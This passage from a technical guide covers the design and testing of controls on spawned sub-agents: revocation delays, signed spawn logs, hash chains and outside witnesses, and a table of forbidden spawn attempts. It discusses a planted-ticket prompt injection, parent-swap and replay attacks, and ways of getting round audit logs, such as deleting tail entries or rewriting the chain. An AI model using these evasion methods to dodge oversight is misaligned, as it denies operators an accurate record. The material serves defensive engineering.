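
However, if resources accept requests while the status service is down, an attacker who controls a revoked agent can keep it working by overloading that service. If resources refuse requests, the same attack can only stop work, which is usually the smaller harm.

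A cache makes this choice less severe, because with a 60-second cache many calls still succeed through an outage of a few seconds. Lee and Lee note that when the service goes down, their cached client keeps approving actions for the rest of its window. This is acceptable if the team had already accepted a revocation delay of that length. Extending old answers until the service returns is not acceptable, because the delay then has no limit. Trujillo requires a resource to consult revocation status at every validation, which may rule out such a cache, although he permits certificate revocation lists, which are published only at intervals.

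Short-lived credentials avoid the status lookup. If Summariser's credential lasts 60 seconds and the registry stops renewing it after Reader's revocation, the longest delay is again 60 seconds. Agents also stop automatically if the registry is down, but an outage of more than a minute stops every agent. Renewals are more frequent too, so a child that runs for 900 seconds needs 15 credentials instead of one.

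### The cost of cutting a healthy branch

Revoking Reader also stops Summariser, which may have done nothing wrong. At 300 seconds the team loses little work, because Summariser has been running for only 100 seconds. In a larger branch with 30 agents that have each worked for ten minutes, the team would lose a combined five hours of work.

A simple comparison helps decide whether to cut. Let p be the chance that the branch is compromised, H the harm that cutting it would prevent, and W the value of the work lost if it is healthy. Cutting is worthwhile when

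p × H > (1 − p) × W

If the work is worth $50 and the harm would be $5,000, the team should cut the branch whenever p is above about 1%. For a branch that can only read public documents, H may be so small that the team can investigate before cutting it. The formula leaves out the damage an abrupt stop can do, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a database. For such jobs, the runtime should let the current indivisible operation finish, as Sato's rules do when an operator orders the stop.

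The team can also make W smaller in advance by having the runtime save each ticket's summary, with the time and the agent's identifier, as Summariser completes it. A replacement can then start where Summariser stopped. The team can trust the summaries that Summariser finished before any agent in the branch opened the planted ticket, but it should redo the rest.

Another option is to suspend the branch while someone investigates. The registry marks the credentials as temporarily invalid and the runtime pauses the processes, so a false alarm only delays the work. The pause doesn't extend the credentials' expiry times, however, so Summariser would need a new credential if the investigation lasted more than 1,020 seconds.

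Lee and Lee's design offers the least choice, because the owner can revoke only the agreement. Revoking it stops R, Reader, Fixer and Summariser together. To cut off one child, the two companies have to amend the agreement. Lee and Lee accept this limitation in exchange for a single deciding authority. A team that expects to remove individual agents during a job needs credentials it can revoke separately.

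## Recording spawns so that the tree can be rebuilt

To revoke a branch, the team has to know which agents belong to it. Suppose a developer notices that an agent has copied the company's configuration files into a folder that its public website serves. The agent has already finished, so an investigator has to answer five questions from records alone.

- Which agent made the change?
- Which agent created it?
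- On whose authority did it act?
- Which scopes did it hold?
- What else did its parent create, or try to create?

### What a spawn record should contain

Trujillo's draft requires a log entry for every spawn request, whether the registry accepts or refuses it. The table compares that entry with what the investigator needs.

| Subject | Useful fields | In Trujillo's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The child | Identifier, spawn nonce | Both |
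| The parent | Identifier, nonce of the parent's own spawn | Identifier only |
| Authority | Who started the root, version of the policy in force | Neither, though a spawn across companies has a grant identifier |
| Permissions | Requested and granted scopes | Both |
| Other limits | Tools, sandbox mode, budget, expiry | None |
| Decision | Time, outcome, reason for a refusal | All |
| Instructions | Hash of the task text | No |
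| End of life | When and how the child ended | No |
| Integrity | Previous entry's hash, this entry's hash, signature | Hashes only |

The nonce, which also appears in the child's certificate, links a spawn to the child's later actions, even though successive Fixers share one identifier. If the repository logs the nonce with every write, the investigator can match each write to exactly one spawn.

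Summariser's entry identifies its parent less precisely, because it names Reader but not which run of Reader. Only one Reader can hold a live certificate at a time, so the investigator can assume the parent was the latest Reader spawned before that entry. Recording the parent's nonce would make this assumption unnecessary.

The root agent, R, has no spawn entry because no agent spawned it. A builder should add an entry that identifies the person or service that started the job. Each spawn entry also needs the policy version. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether a request at 10:05 came before or after a policy change made in the same minute.

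The spawn record in Sato's draft fills several of these gaps. It includes the parent's session and mandate, the child's tools and resource budget, and how many further layers the child may create. The kernel signs the record and writes a separate event when the child's identity expires. However, the parent assigns the child's task only after the kernel has signed the record, so the task needs its own linked entry.

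*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a delegation record that covers the task, the origin of its inputs, the capabilities passed on and the result returned. The full text is stored separately, and the record points to it with a hash. At the paper's illustrative 512 bytes per event, one record for each agent in a tree of 156 would take about 80 kilobytes, so there is little reason to leave out useful fields.

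### Why refused requests belong in the log

When the registry refuses Reader's request for a Summariser with mail:send, no child is created. Without an entry for the refusal, the log would contain no record of the attempt.

The reason field makes a refusal easier to interpret, since a failed scope check is more suspicious than a parent already having the maximum number of children. In Trujillo's format, the reason names the admission check that failed. But the registry rejects a replayed request before those checks begin, so the format needs another value for replays. According to the draft, the log records each request's own timestamp, but the entry has a field only for the time of the registry's decision. Recording both times would help an investigator distinguish a replay from a slow clock.

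The parent's name on a refused request may be false. Because the draft doesn't require requesters to prove that they hold the parent's key, an outsider could fill the log with refusals in Reader's name. Each refusal's log entry should record whether the requester proved that they held the key.

### Three entries in a hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is

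hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash formula. For the first entry, Trujillo sets the previous hash to 64 zeros. The table shows three entries from the ticket-handling job, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones.

| Entry | Time | Event | Previous hash | Entry hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 s | R requests Reader: allowed | 0000 | 7a3f |
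| 2 | 200 s | Reader requests Summariser with tickets:read: allowed | 7a3f | c918 |
| 3 | 230 s | Reader requests Summariser with mail:send: denied | c918 | 04be |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 to name R as the parent instead of Reader. An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets 51d2, which doesn't match the stored c918. If the editor also replaces the stored hash with 51d2, entry 2 looks correct by itself, but entry 3 still gives c918 as the previous hash. To hide the change, the editor has to update the hashes in entry 3 and every later entry.

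### What the chain cannot detect

Deleting entries from the end leaves no mismatch. If someone removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still verify, and the only evidence against Reader is gone.

The log's keeper can also rewrite the whole chain, because computing the hashes requires no secret. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured less than 15 microseconds per hash-chain update, so recomputing a million entries would take under 15 seconds.

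A hash chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when its writer added it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the runtime of aider, an open-source coding agent, and making the runtime falsify its own records. In 14 runs the runtime left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This fits the older literature on tamper-evident logging, from which the paper cites Schneier and Kelsey (1999) and Crosby and Wallach (2009). Such logs can expose later changes to an entry, but not an entry that was false from the start.

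Records can also lose events without any attack. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the unmodified runtime rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because of an invalid argument. Spawn requests are usually tool calls, so a runtime that works this way could lose the refused spawn requests that an investigator wants to see.

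Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked people and models to judge whether records had been altered. By majority vote, the human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones.

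### Checkpoints and outside witnesses

A signed checkpoint protects the end of the log. At 240 seconds, the registry could sign a statement that the log has three entries and ends in 04be, then send it to a party outside the team. If someone later deletes entry 3, the log no longer matches the statement. The same is true if the log's keeper rewrites it, because the keeper cannot change the statement it already sent.

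Keeping a copy of each checkpoint out of the log keeper's control matters more than signing it, because a keeper who holds both the signing key and every checkpoint can replace them all. The keeper can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints could leave almost an hour of events exposed.

A checkpoint cannot reveal an event that was never logged. To detect one, the team needs a second recorder that observes the same events independently. Dai and colleagues placed one at two points that the runtime has to use: its connection to the model and its access to processes and files. Software then compared the recorder's ledger with the runtime's own record. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, while entries found only in the record were fabrications or altered messages.

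With comparison rules fixed in advance, the method detected 64 of 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The model provider's own copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly, which provided an independent check even on the ledger's operator. The tests covered fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and they do not establish how well the method works on a large tree of agents.

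The runtime should write the log instead of the agent, as is usually advised, because a manipulated model could omit its own requests. These results also qualify that advice. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which one component decides on every change that subagents propose and is the only writer of the log, with exactly one entry per decision. Someone who controls that component controls the whole log. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found no record in any of them that an outsider could check independently. Language models made those judgments from the source code, though a model from another vendor also found none.

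Trujillo requires tamper-evident logs that agents cannot delete and recommends keeping the log infrastructure outside the agents' control. His draft has no checkpoints or outside witnesses, but it requires each company in a cross-company spawn to keep its own audit trail, which gives an investigator two accounts to compare. Within one company, the registry and the runtime can each keep an audit trail for the same purpose if different administrators control them.

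The service that receives an agent's call can also provide evidence of it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that this service sign a receipt for each action. If the agent's operator deleted its own entry for Fixer's write, the operator would still have to explain the repository's receipt.

### Mandato's log and the cost of keeping records

Mandato, the proxy that checks tool calls against signed mandates, combines several of these measures. It records each decision to permit or deny a call, along with the evidence, in a hash-chained log. It periodically anchors the log with a qualified timestamp, a signed statement of the time from a provider certified under European Union rules. According to the documentation, entries are exposed between timestamps, and shorter intervals cost more.

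There are no published measurements of Mandato's log, but the evaluation plan includes timing an independent check of one million records on ordinary hardware. Figures from other systems suggest this would be manageable. In the Notarized Agents tests, a batch check of 100,000 receipts took about 32 seconds of processor time, so a million would take a little over five minutes at the same rate. This is only a rough estimate because Mandato's records have a different structure.

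Writing the records also takes little time compared with waiting for a model. *Notarized Agents* reports that creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record. At that rate, 200 calls by Summariser would add about 1.7 seconds.

A team can prove one entry to an outsider without revealing the rest by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. An outsider who already has that final hash needs only the hashes along one path to check an entry. In *Right to History* (2026), the proof for one entry among 10,000 contained 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total. Producing it took about 19 milliseconds because the paper's prototype loaded the whole tree first. The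 prototype handled roughly 390 to 450 actions per second, which is enough for one person's agents but possibly not for a large company's.

### Joining spawns to tool calls

The spawn log shows that Fixer existed, but Fixer's write appears in the record of tool calls. Developers usually group such calls into traces, each following one request through several services. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that traces and ordinary audit logs cannot, in general, show which delegation a call belonged to.

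Suppose two jobs run at the same time under one service account, and the logs contain six calls with no job identifier. If each job made at least one call, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide the calls between them. Timestamps and trace IDs may make some divisions more likely, but one job can produce several traces, and one trace can include calls from several delegations.

Their remedy is to attach the delegation's identifier to each call when it happens. A gateway between the agents and their tools adds it, along with a link to the parent delegation, so one query can return every action by an agent and its descendants. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it "unbound" instead of leaving the field blank. An investigator can then tell a call that had no delegation from one whose data went missing.

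In a small test deployment, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each event, and the gateway's delay stayed below 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls. Queries about descendants took one or two operations instead of five to eight. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead in production. The gateway also cannot detect calls that bypass it.

Sato makes a similar join by putting the same identifier in the spawn record and every later trace entry for the child. The kernel computes this identifier from the parent's identifier and the spawn record's number. Anyone who knows those two values can compute it too, so it helps to find related entries but doesn't prove who wrote them.

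The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in auditing, according to the IETF Internet-Draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026). The draft proposes a proxy that produces signed receipts for MCP calls. If the proxy also recorded the spawn nonce, an investigator could go directly from a receipt to the spawn of the agent that made the call.

### Rebuilding the tree after the planted ticket

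Suppose the registry added a fourth entry at 260 seconds, when R spawned Fixer with repo:read and repo:write. Fixer published the configuration files at 290 seconds. The investigator starts with that write.

1. The repository's log gives the nonce in the writer's certificate, which matches entry 4. The writer was Fixer, and its scopes allowed the change.
2. Entry 4 names R as Fixer's parent. R's root entry shows that the team started it.
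3. A search for R's other requests finds Reader in entry 1.
4. A search for Reader's requests finds Summariser in entry 2 and the refused request for mail:send in entry 3.
5. Searches for requests by Fixer and Summariser find none, so the tree is complete.

Following the tree up from Fixer leads to R, and neither agent had requested anything unusual. The investigator finds Reader's refused request only by searching back down the tree, and that request is a reason to examine what Reader had read.

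Fixer's certificate names R, so an investigator could trace the tree upward from Fixer even if the registry had lost its log. But R's certificate lists only the children R may create, not those it did create, so finding R's other children requires the log or a complete archive of issued certificates.

The tree also doesn't show how the attacker's paragraph reached Fixer. To find out, the investigator has to compare Fixer's stored task with its hash and look for the paragraph in the task. If R included it there, the investigator next checks Reader's report to R. Reader's tool calls should then show when it opened the ticket.

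*AgentTracer* (2026) can help with this search inside a single agent. It turns the agent's log into a graph that links the user's request, outside material and later tool calls, then looks for calls that depart from the request. This covers the step from reading the ticket to acting on it, which a spawn tree leaves out.

A chain that crosses companies may have no shared registry to search. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes that each company's runtime sign its agents' outputs and each agent's place in the chain. Each record includes the agent's depth, so if Summariser's record gives a depth of 2 but the chain contains only one ancestor, the investigator knows that a record is missing.

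If only the child's company signs the link to its parent, an attacker who steals the child's key can attach the child to any parent whose record is visible, and the investigation may blame the wrong company. In testing, requiring the parent's company to sign the link as well prevented this. A complete verification on Amazon's cloud took an average of 5 milliseconds, excluding the time for encrypted connections and for running the models.

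### Three alarms worth setting

An investigator uses these records after the harm, but software can watch the same records while agents are running.

A burst of refusals suggests that an agent is testing its limits. If honest parents made one faulty request in 50, and the faults were independent, three refusals in a row would happen by chance about eight times in a million. But a confused model may repeat the same mistake, so three refusals for different children or scopes are stronger evidence than three copies of one request. The team should also count refusals across the whole tree, because an attacker could spread attempts among siblings. Even one request for mail:send from Reader should raise an alarm, because Reader's template can never include it. The system should revoke Reader automatically only if the requester proved that it held Reader's key. Otherwise, an outsider could use false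 requests to stop Reader.

An active agent with no spawn record is more serious. Someone may have started a copy of the runtime from a command line, or entries may be missing from the log. Software can find such agents by comparing the registry's log with the runtime's list of sessions, the resources' logs and the model provider's usage records. Sato requires the kernel to commit the spawn record before the child starts, so any running child without a record breaks the rules. Trujillo has the registry write its entry as part of issuing the certificate, but doesn't specify which comes first. If the registry issued the certificate first and crashed before writing the entry, a legitimate child could trigger the alarm. Writing the entry first avoids this, though a crash may then leave a record for a child that never ran.

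If an action succeeds after revocation, the resource either hasn't received the revocation or isn't checking for it. An alarm for this needs the time of each revocation, which Trujillo's spawn entry doesn't include, so the registry has to log revocations separately. The alarm also has to allow for known delays. If Reader is revoked at 300 seconds and the cache lasts 60 seconds, Summariser's calls may succeed until 360 seconds. With two more seconds allowed for clock differences, a successful call after 362 seconds should raise the alarm. The team should still review the calls made between 300 and 360 seconds, since even an expected delay may have allowed harm.

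### The privacy cost of keeping task text

Task text is often the best evidence of an attack, but it may also contain a customer's name, complaint or password. If every spawn entry includes the full task, anyone who can search the log can read that information, and so can any outside witness who holds a copy.

If a customer's complaint is part of a hashed entry, deleting it later changes the entry and breaks the chain. If the log holds only the complaint's hash, the team can delete the text from its separate store and the chain still verifies. The team should also delete the random value added to the text before hashing, or someone could still test guesses against the hash.

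The team then has to decide how long to keep the text. If it deletes tasks after 30 days and discovers the planted ticket on day 40, it can still rebuild the tree, but may never learn what R told Fixer to do. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine tasks on schedule but keep the text for any tree that triggered an alarm. Access to the text should require a separate permission that no agent holds.

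Mishra and Sharad's gateway records no prompts, but a log without them still isn't anonymous, because a list of the files and tickets an agent opened can reveal a good deal about a customer or an employee. Trujillo also warns that the certificate carries a template's owner field to every service the agent contacts. Instead of an email address, he recommends an identifier that only the owner's company can connect to a person.

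## Testing a spawn control and judging how mature the designs are

A team can test its spawn control by attempting what the control forbids. The table lists twelve attempts for the ticket-handling team. Each starts from a fresh tree in which Reader's credential expires at 1,020 seconds. The ticket system caches revocation answers for 60 seconds.

| Attempt | Expected refusal | Log entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
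| Wider scope: Reader requests Summariser with tickets:read and mail:send | Registry: Reader lacks mail:send | Registry: denied, scope check, no scopes granted |
| Empty request: Reader requests Summariser with no scopes | Registry: the request names no scope | Registry: denied, empty request |
| Unlisted child: Reader requests Fixer | Registry: Reader's certificate doesn't list Fixer | Registry: denied, listed-child check |
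| Weaker sandbox: a sandboxed Reader requests an unsandboxed Summariser | Runtime: the child would escape the parent's sandbox | Runtime: denied, both sandbox modes |
| Second spawn path: the tester repeats the spawn attempts through a chat command, a fork or an external agent | The same refusal as through the spawn tool | The same entry, plus the path |
| Replay: the tester resends a refused request 40 seconds later | Registry: nonce already used | Registry: denied, replay |
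| Missing key: an outsider presents a copy of Reader's certificate | Registry: the sender can't prove it holds Reader's key | Registry: denied, requester unproven |
| Race: R has four of its five children and sends two valid requests at once | Registry: refuses exactly one | Registry: one allowed, one denied for the child count |
| Child outliving its parent: Summariser requests 900 seconds at 200 seconds, then calls at 1,021 | Ticket system: credential expired | Ticket system: denied, expired |
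| Forged parent: Summariser presents a chain that names R as its parent | Ticket system: Summariser's certificate names Reader | Ticket system: denied, parent mismatch |
| Action after revocation: the team revokes Reader at 300 seconds and Summariser calls at 363 | Ticket system: a parent in the chain is revoked | Ticket system: denied, Reader's identifier |
| Policy store down: Reader makes a valid request during an outage | Registry: can't complete a check | Registry: denied, policy store unreachable |

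The tester should send the requests directly to the registry, runtime or ticket system instead of asking a model to make them, because a well-behaved model may decline to ask for mail:send, which leaves the control untested. After each refused spawn, the tester should confirm that no new process is running, that nobody received a credential and that the child count hasn't changed.

Each forbidden attempt needs a matching request that should succeed, because a registry that refused everything would pass most of these tests. Matching requests can also expose mistakes in a specification. PEDIGREE's verification steps compare each parent's name with an entry in the child's list of ancestors, but that list contains token identifiers. A resource that followed these steps literally would reject every legitimate child. Only a valid request would reveal the problem, because the forbidden attempts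 would fail as expected.

OpenClaw needed three releases to apply one sandbox check to three ways of spawning an agent, which is why the second-path test matters. Eight of the other attempts are spawn requests, and each has to be tested with every way of creating an agent, so a product with four ways needs 32 runs.

The race condition takes even more tries to detect. If two requests collide in 1% of tries, a tester needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a collision. Adding an artificial delay between reading the child count and recording the new child is quicker, because a registry that does these in separate steps will then usually fail on the first try.

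Neither PEDIGREE nor Trujillo's draft requires all twelve refusals. Trujillo's draft has no rule about sandboxes, and its gaps on proof of the requester's key and on a child's lifetime could let two more attempts succeed. PEDIGREE requires that revoking a parent's token invalidate every descendant, but it has no central count of children, so it cannot decide between competing requests for the last available place.

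Trujillo requires implementers to publish test vectors, which are fixed examples of valid and invalid chains. These are useful for testing software that reads certificates, but they cannot test a race condition, a revocation delay or an outage, because those depend on timing and running services.

### Testing with random trees

The twelve attempts cover failures that somebody has already thought of. In property-based testing, a program generates thousands of random cases and checks a rule that should hold in all of them. For a tree of agents, the rule is that no agent holds a scope that any of its ancestors lacks:

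S(d) ⊆ S(a) for every agent d and every ancestor a of d

The program starts with a root and repeatedly picks a random operation, such as spawning a child, revoking an agent, renewing a credential or moving an orphan to a new parent. After each operation, it checks the rule for every live agent. It should use its own simple comparison for this, because reusing the registry's subset function could mask a fault in that function. When a check fails, the program removes operations until it finds the shortest sequence that still causes the failure. A failure found in a tree of 156 agents might be reproduced with one parent and one request for `repo:*`.

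The random requests should include enough valid ones to grow the tree and enough invalid ones to test refusals. Reader holds two of the team's four scopes, so only three of the 15 possible non-empty requests are valid. If the team had 20 scopes, only three requests in more than a million would be valid, and the tree would almost never grow. If the program drew requests only from the parent's scopes, it would never test a refusal. A better generator draws half its requests from the parent's scopes and adds one forbidden scope to the rest. It should also try awkward inputs, such as wildcards, capital letters and empty lists.

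If permissions never change after a spawn, the program only needs to compare each child with its parent, because a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original. But if the team withdraws tickets:read from Reader while Summariser is running, Summariser's credential will contain a scope that its parent lacks. This may be harmless if the ticket system checks the whole chain and refuses the call. The program should therefore test which calls the resources accept as well as which scopes the credentials list.

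The program can also check each token against PEDIGREE's rules on depth, lifetime and policy. Random issue times would expose a weakness in the lifetime rule, which limits a child's token to the time its parent has left. The draft measures a token's lifetime from its issue time to its expiry, and the parent sets both. At 200 seconds, Reader has 820 seconds left. It could give Summariser a token with an issue time of 600 and an expiry of 1,420. That lifetime is 820 seconds, so the token passes if the check uses Reader's remaining time at signing, yet it expires 400 seconds after Reader's. Checking that the child's token expires no later than its parent's prevents this.

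The program should also generate pairs of trees with identical scopes and swap parents between them. Every scope comparison still passes after the swap, so only a check of the parent's identity can detect the swap. Rampalli calls this a parent-swap attack and verifies every ancestor's token again because of it.

If a fault shows up in one of every 1,000 random trees, testing 3,000 trees gives a 95% chance of finding it. If it shows up in one of every million, the same test has only a 0.3% chance.

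### What L3M's proofs cover

A mathematical proof can cover every possible tree of agents, including the rare ones that random testing misses. Amazon's L3M runtime is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Eisenach and colleagues stated rules about the code that runs, and the program won't build if a change breaks a proved rule. An agent's grant is its recorded permissions.

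| Subject | What the proofs establish | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant at the spawn | A child's grant lies within its parent's, and no agent can grant itself anything | Each admission proof covers one decision, not a whole run |
| Grants across the tree | A descendant's grant lies within the root's, after a correction for what each ancestor owns | Grants that a person adds later |
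| Budget | The children's loans plus what the parent keeps never exceed the parent's limit | Later loans and returns |
| Retirement | At the drive level, a parent can start only children that retire when the call ends | Retirement of a whole branch, which the paper describes without naming a theorem |

The correction in the second row is necessary because a descendant's grant can fall outside the grant stored for the root, contrary to the obvious rule. Eisenach and colleagues give an example one level below the root.

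The problem comes from how L3M records ownership. Every agent has its own branches in a shared Git repository. R can use its branches because it owns them, so its stored grant doesn't list them. When R spawns Reader, L3M lets Reader use R's branches and writes that permission into Reader's grant. Reader's grant now includes a permission that R's stored grant lacks, even though R can do everything with those branches that Reader can.

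The corrected rule adds what each ancestor owns. In simplified notation,

G(d) ⊆ G(root) ∪ Own(a₁) ∪ … ∪ Own(aₙ)

where G is an agent's grant, a₁ to aₙ are the ancestors of agent d, and Own(a) covers a's own branches and mail permissions. A random test of the simple rule would probably have found the same counterexample. The proof goes further by showing that the corrected rule has no exceptions in any set of grants that agents themselves can create.

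The corrected rule is still weaker than the one in the random-tree test. L3M checks a later grant against the agent that issues it, which may be the recipient's grandparent. Under L3M, R could give Summariser write access to the code after the spawn, even though Reader, the agent between them, has none. L3M permits this by design, but the random-tree test would report it as a failure, so a builder has to choose between the two rules before writing the tests.

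The proofs also depend on software they do not cover, including Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and Git. L3M's tools act by presenting capability tokens, and the build process rejects code that tries to forge one, but nobody has proved that this check catches every attempt. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks work together, but they do not claim a theorem about a whole session. The guarantees do not cover an agent with an unsandboxed command line.

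The proofs don't depend on the model behaving well, and are meant to hold even when it follows every instruction an attacker gives it. They therefore don't show that a permitted action is sensible, and a misled Fixer could still damage any file it is allowed to edit.

An auditor should confirm that the program builds and also read the theorems. A change that breaks a theorem stops the build, but the program still builds if someone weakens the theorem's wording. Comparing each theorem's wording with an independent copy at every release would catch this.

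L3M is an early system, and the paper's experiments measured how well it performs ordinary tasks, not how well it resists attacks. On 37 command-line tasks with Claude Opus 5 and up to three attempts each, L3M solved 41.7% with a command line and no review of its calls. Without a command line, using only tools whose effects L3M can undo or has limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks turned off. Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the security design.

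### The standing of the drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF warns readers to cite Internet-Drafts only as work in progress. In September 2026, the IETF's document tracker listed Trujillo's draft as an individual document with no publication stream and no responsible area director. Version 03 is dated 4 September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027.

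This specification is the fourth version since Trujillo submitted the first in May. He reports that the latest changes all came from implementing the previous text, when three implementations handled the same questions in three different ways. An earlier revision made four changes that broke compatibility. Testing a specification by implementing it is a good way to improve it, but these changes also show that the design has not settled.

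Trujillo wrote all three implementations himself, and two of them still follow the first version. He acknowledges that an implementation by an unrelated party would be more informative than all three. No authority certifies conformance, so a buyer should ask a vendor which version its product follows and how the product did on the test vectors.

PEDIGREE is at an earlier stage. Its only version in the tracker's August record dates from April 2026 and expires on 27 October 2026. The header names an IETF working group and the "Standards Track", but the tracker lists the draft as individual, so neither label means the IETF has adopted it. Rampalli lists one finished implementation, in Go, from his own company.

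*Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026), a similar proposal that is also a first version, links an agent's identity to its capabilities, delegated authority and provenance. Its intended status is only experimental. A team that builds on any of these drafts should keep its spawn checks separate from the certificate or token format, because it may have to replace that format later.

### Official guidance

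The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sets out considerations for a possible project. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how organizations use agents and which standards they follow. It also asked about identifying and authorizing agents, auditing their actions and limiting prompt injection.

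The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Identiverse). The NCCoE has since released a summary of them and opened an online resource hub. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST), now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the paper used "AI". The page still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and leaves open whether a demonstration is the right next step.

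Other accounts suggest that the plans are further along. Identiverse describes an NCCoE demonstration project as planned. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* (FedScoop), an opinion piece by a security company's chief executive, reports that the NCCoE outlined such a project in September for DevSecOps, the practice of building security into software development. In *NIST Explores AI's Role in DevSecOps* (GovCIO Media & Research), NIST computer scientist Michael Ogata describes a similar focus, including tracing agents' actions to accountable people. A working demonstration could give builders a common example to test against, but so far the concept paper and project page contain no requirements that an auditor could apply to a spawn control.

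OWASP, a software-security organization, publishes a yearly report on agent security. According to *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security), the 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists actual software flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports. A tester can use records like these to add more attempts to the table.

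### How common these controls are

There is no reliable figure for how many agent frameworks narrow scopes, limit depth or revoke a whole branch. A widely repeated claim is that 93% of agent projects rely on unscoped API keys, which give full access to whoever holds them. *Unscoped API Keys in AI Agent Frameworks* (CraftedSignal, 2026), an alert in a threat feed, attributes the figure to a March 2026 audit of 30 frameworks published on a site called Grantex, so 93% would be 28 frameworks. According to the alert, none of the 30 could revoke an individual agent's access, and child agents inherited their parents' full credentials.

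These findings warrant caution because the alert doesn't say how the auditors chose the frameworks, what they counted as a control or whether they had a product to sell. It also lists the audit's own web address as an indicator of compromise, which appears to be a mistake and suggests that nobody checked the alert carefully.

The blog post *The Subagent That Inherited a System Prompt It Should Not Have Seen* (Pan) cites an audit with the same 93% figure and adds that no project limited depth. OpenClaw, which was in the Grantex sample, had a documented depth limit by May 2026, so if the two audits are the same, that claim was either wrong or soon out of date. Codex, Claude Code and ClickHouse's agent builder also have documented depth limits. Four products are too few to estimate how common such limits are, and the limits don't show whether a product narrows a child's scopes or revokes the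 child's descendants.
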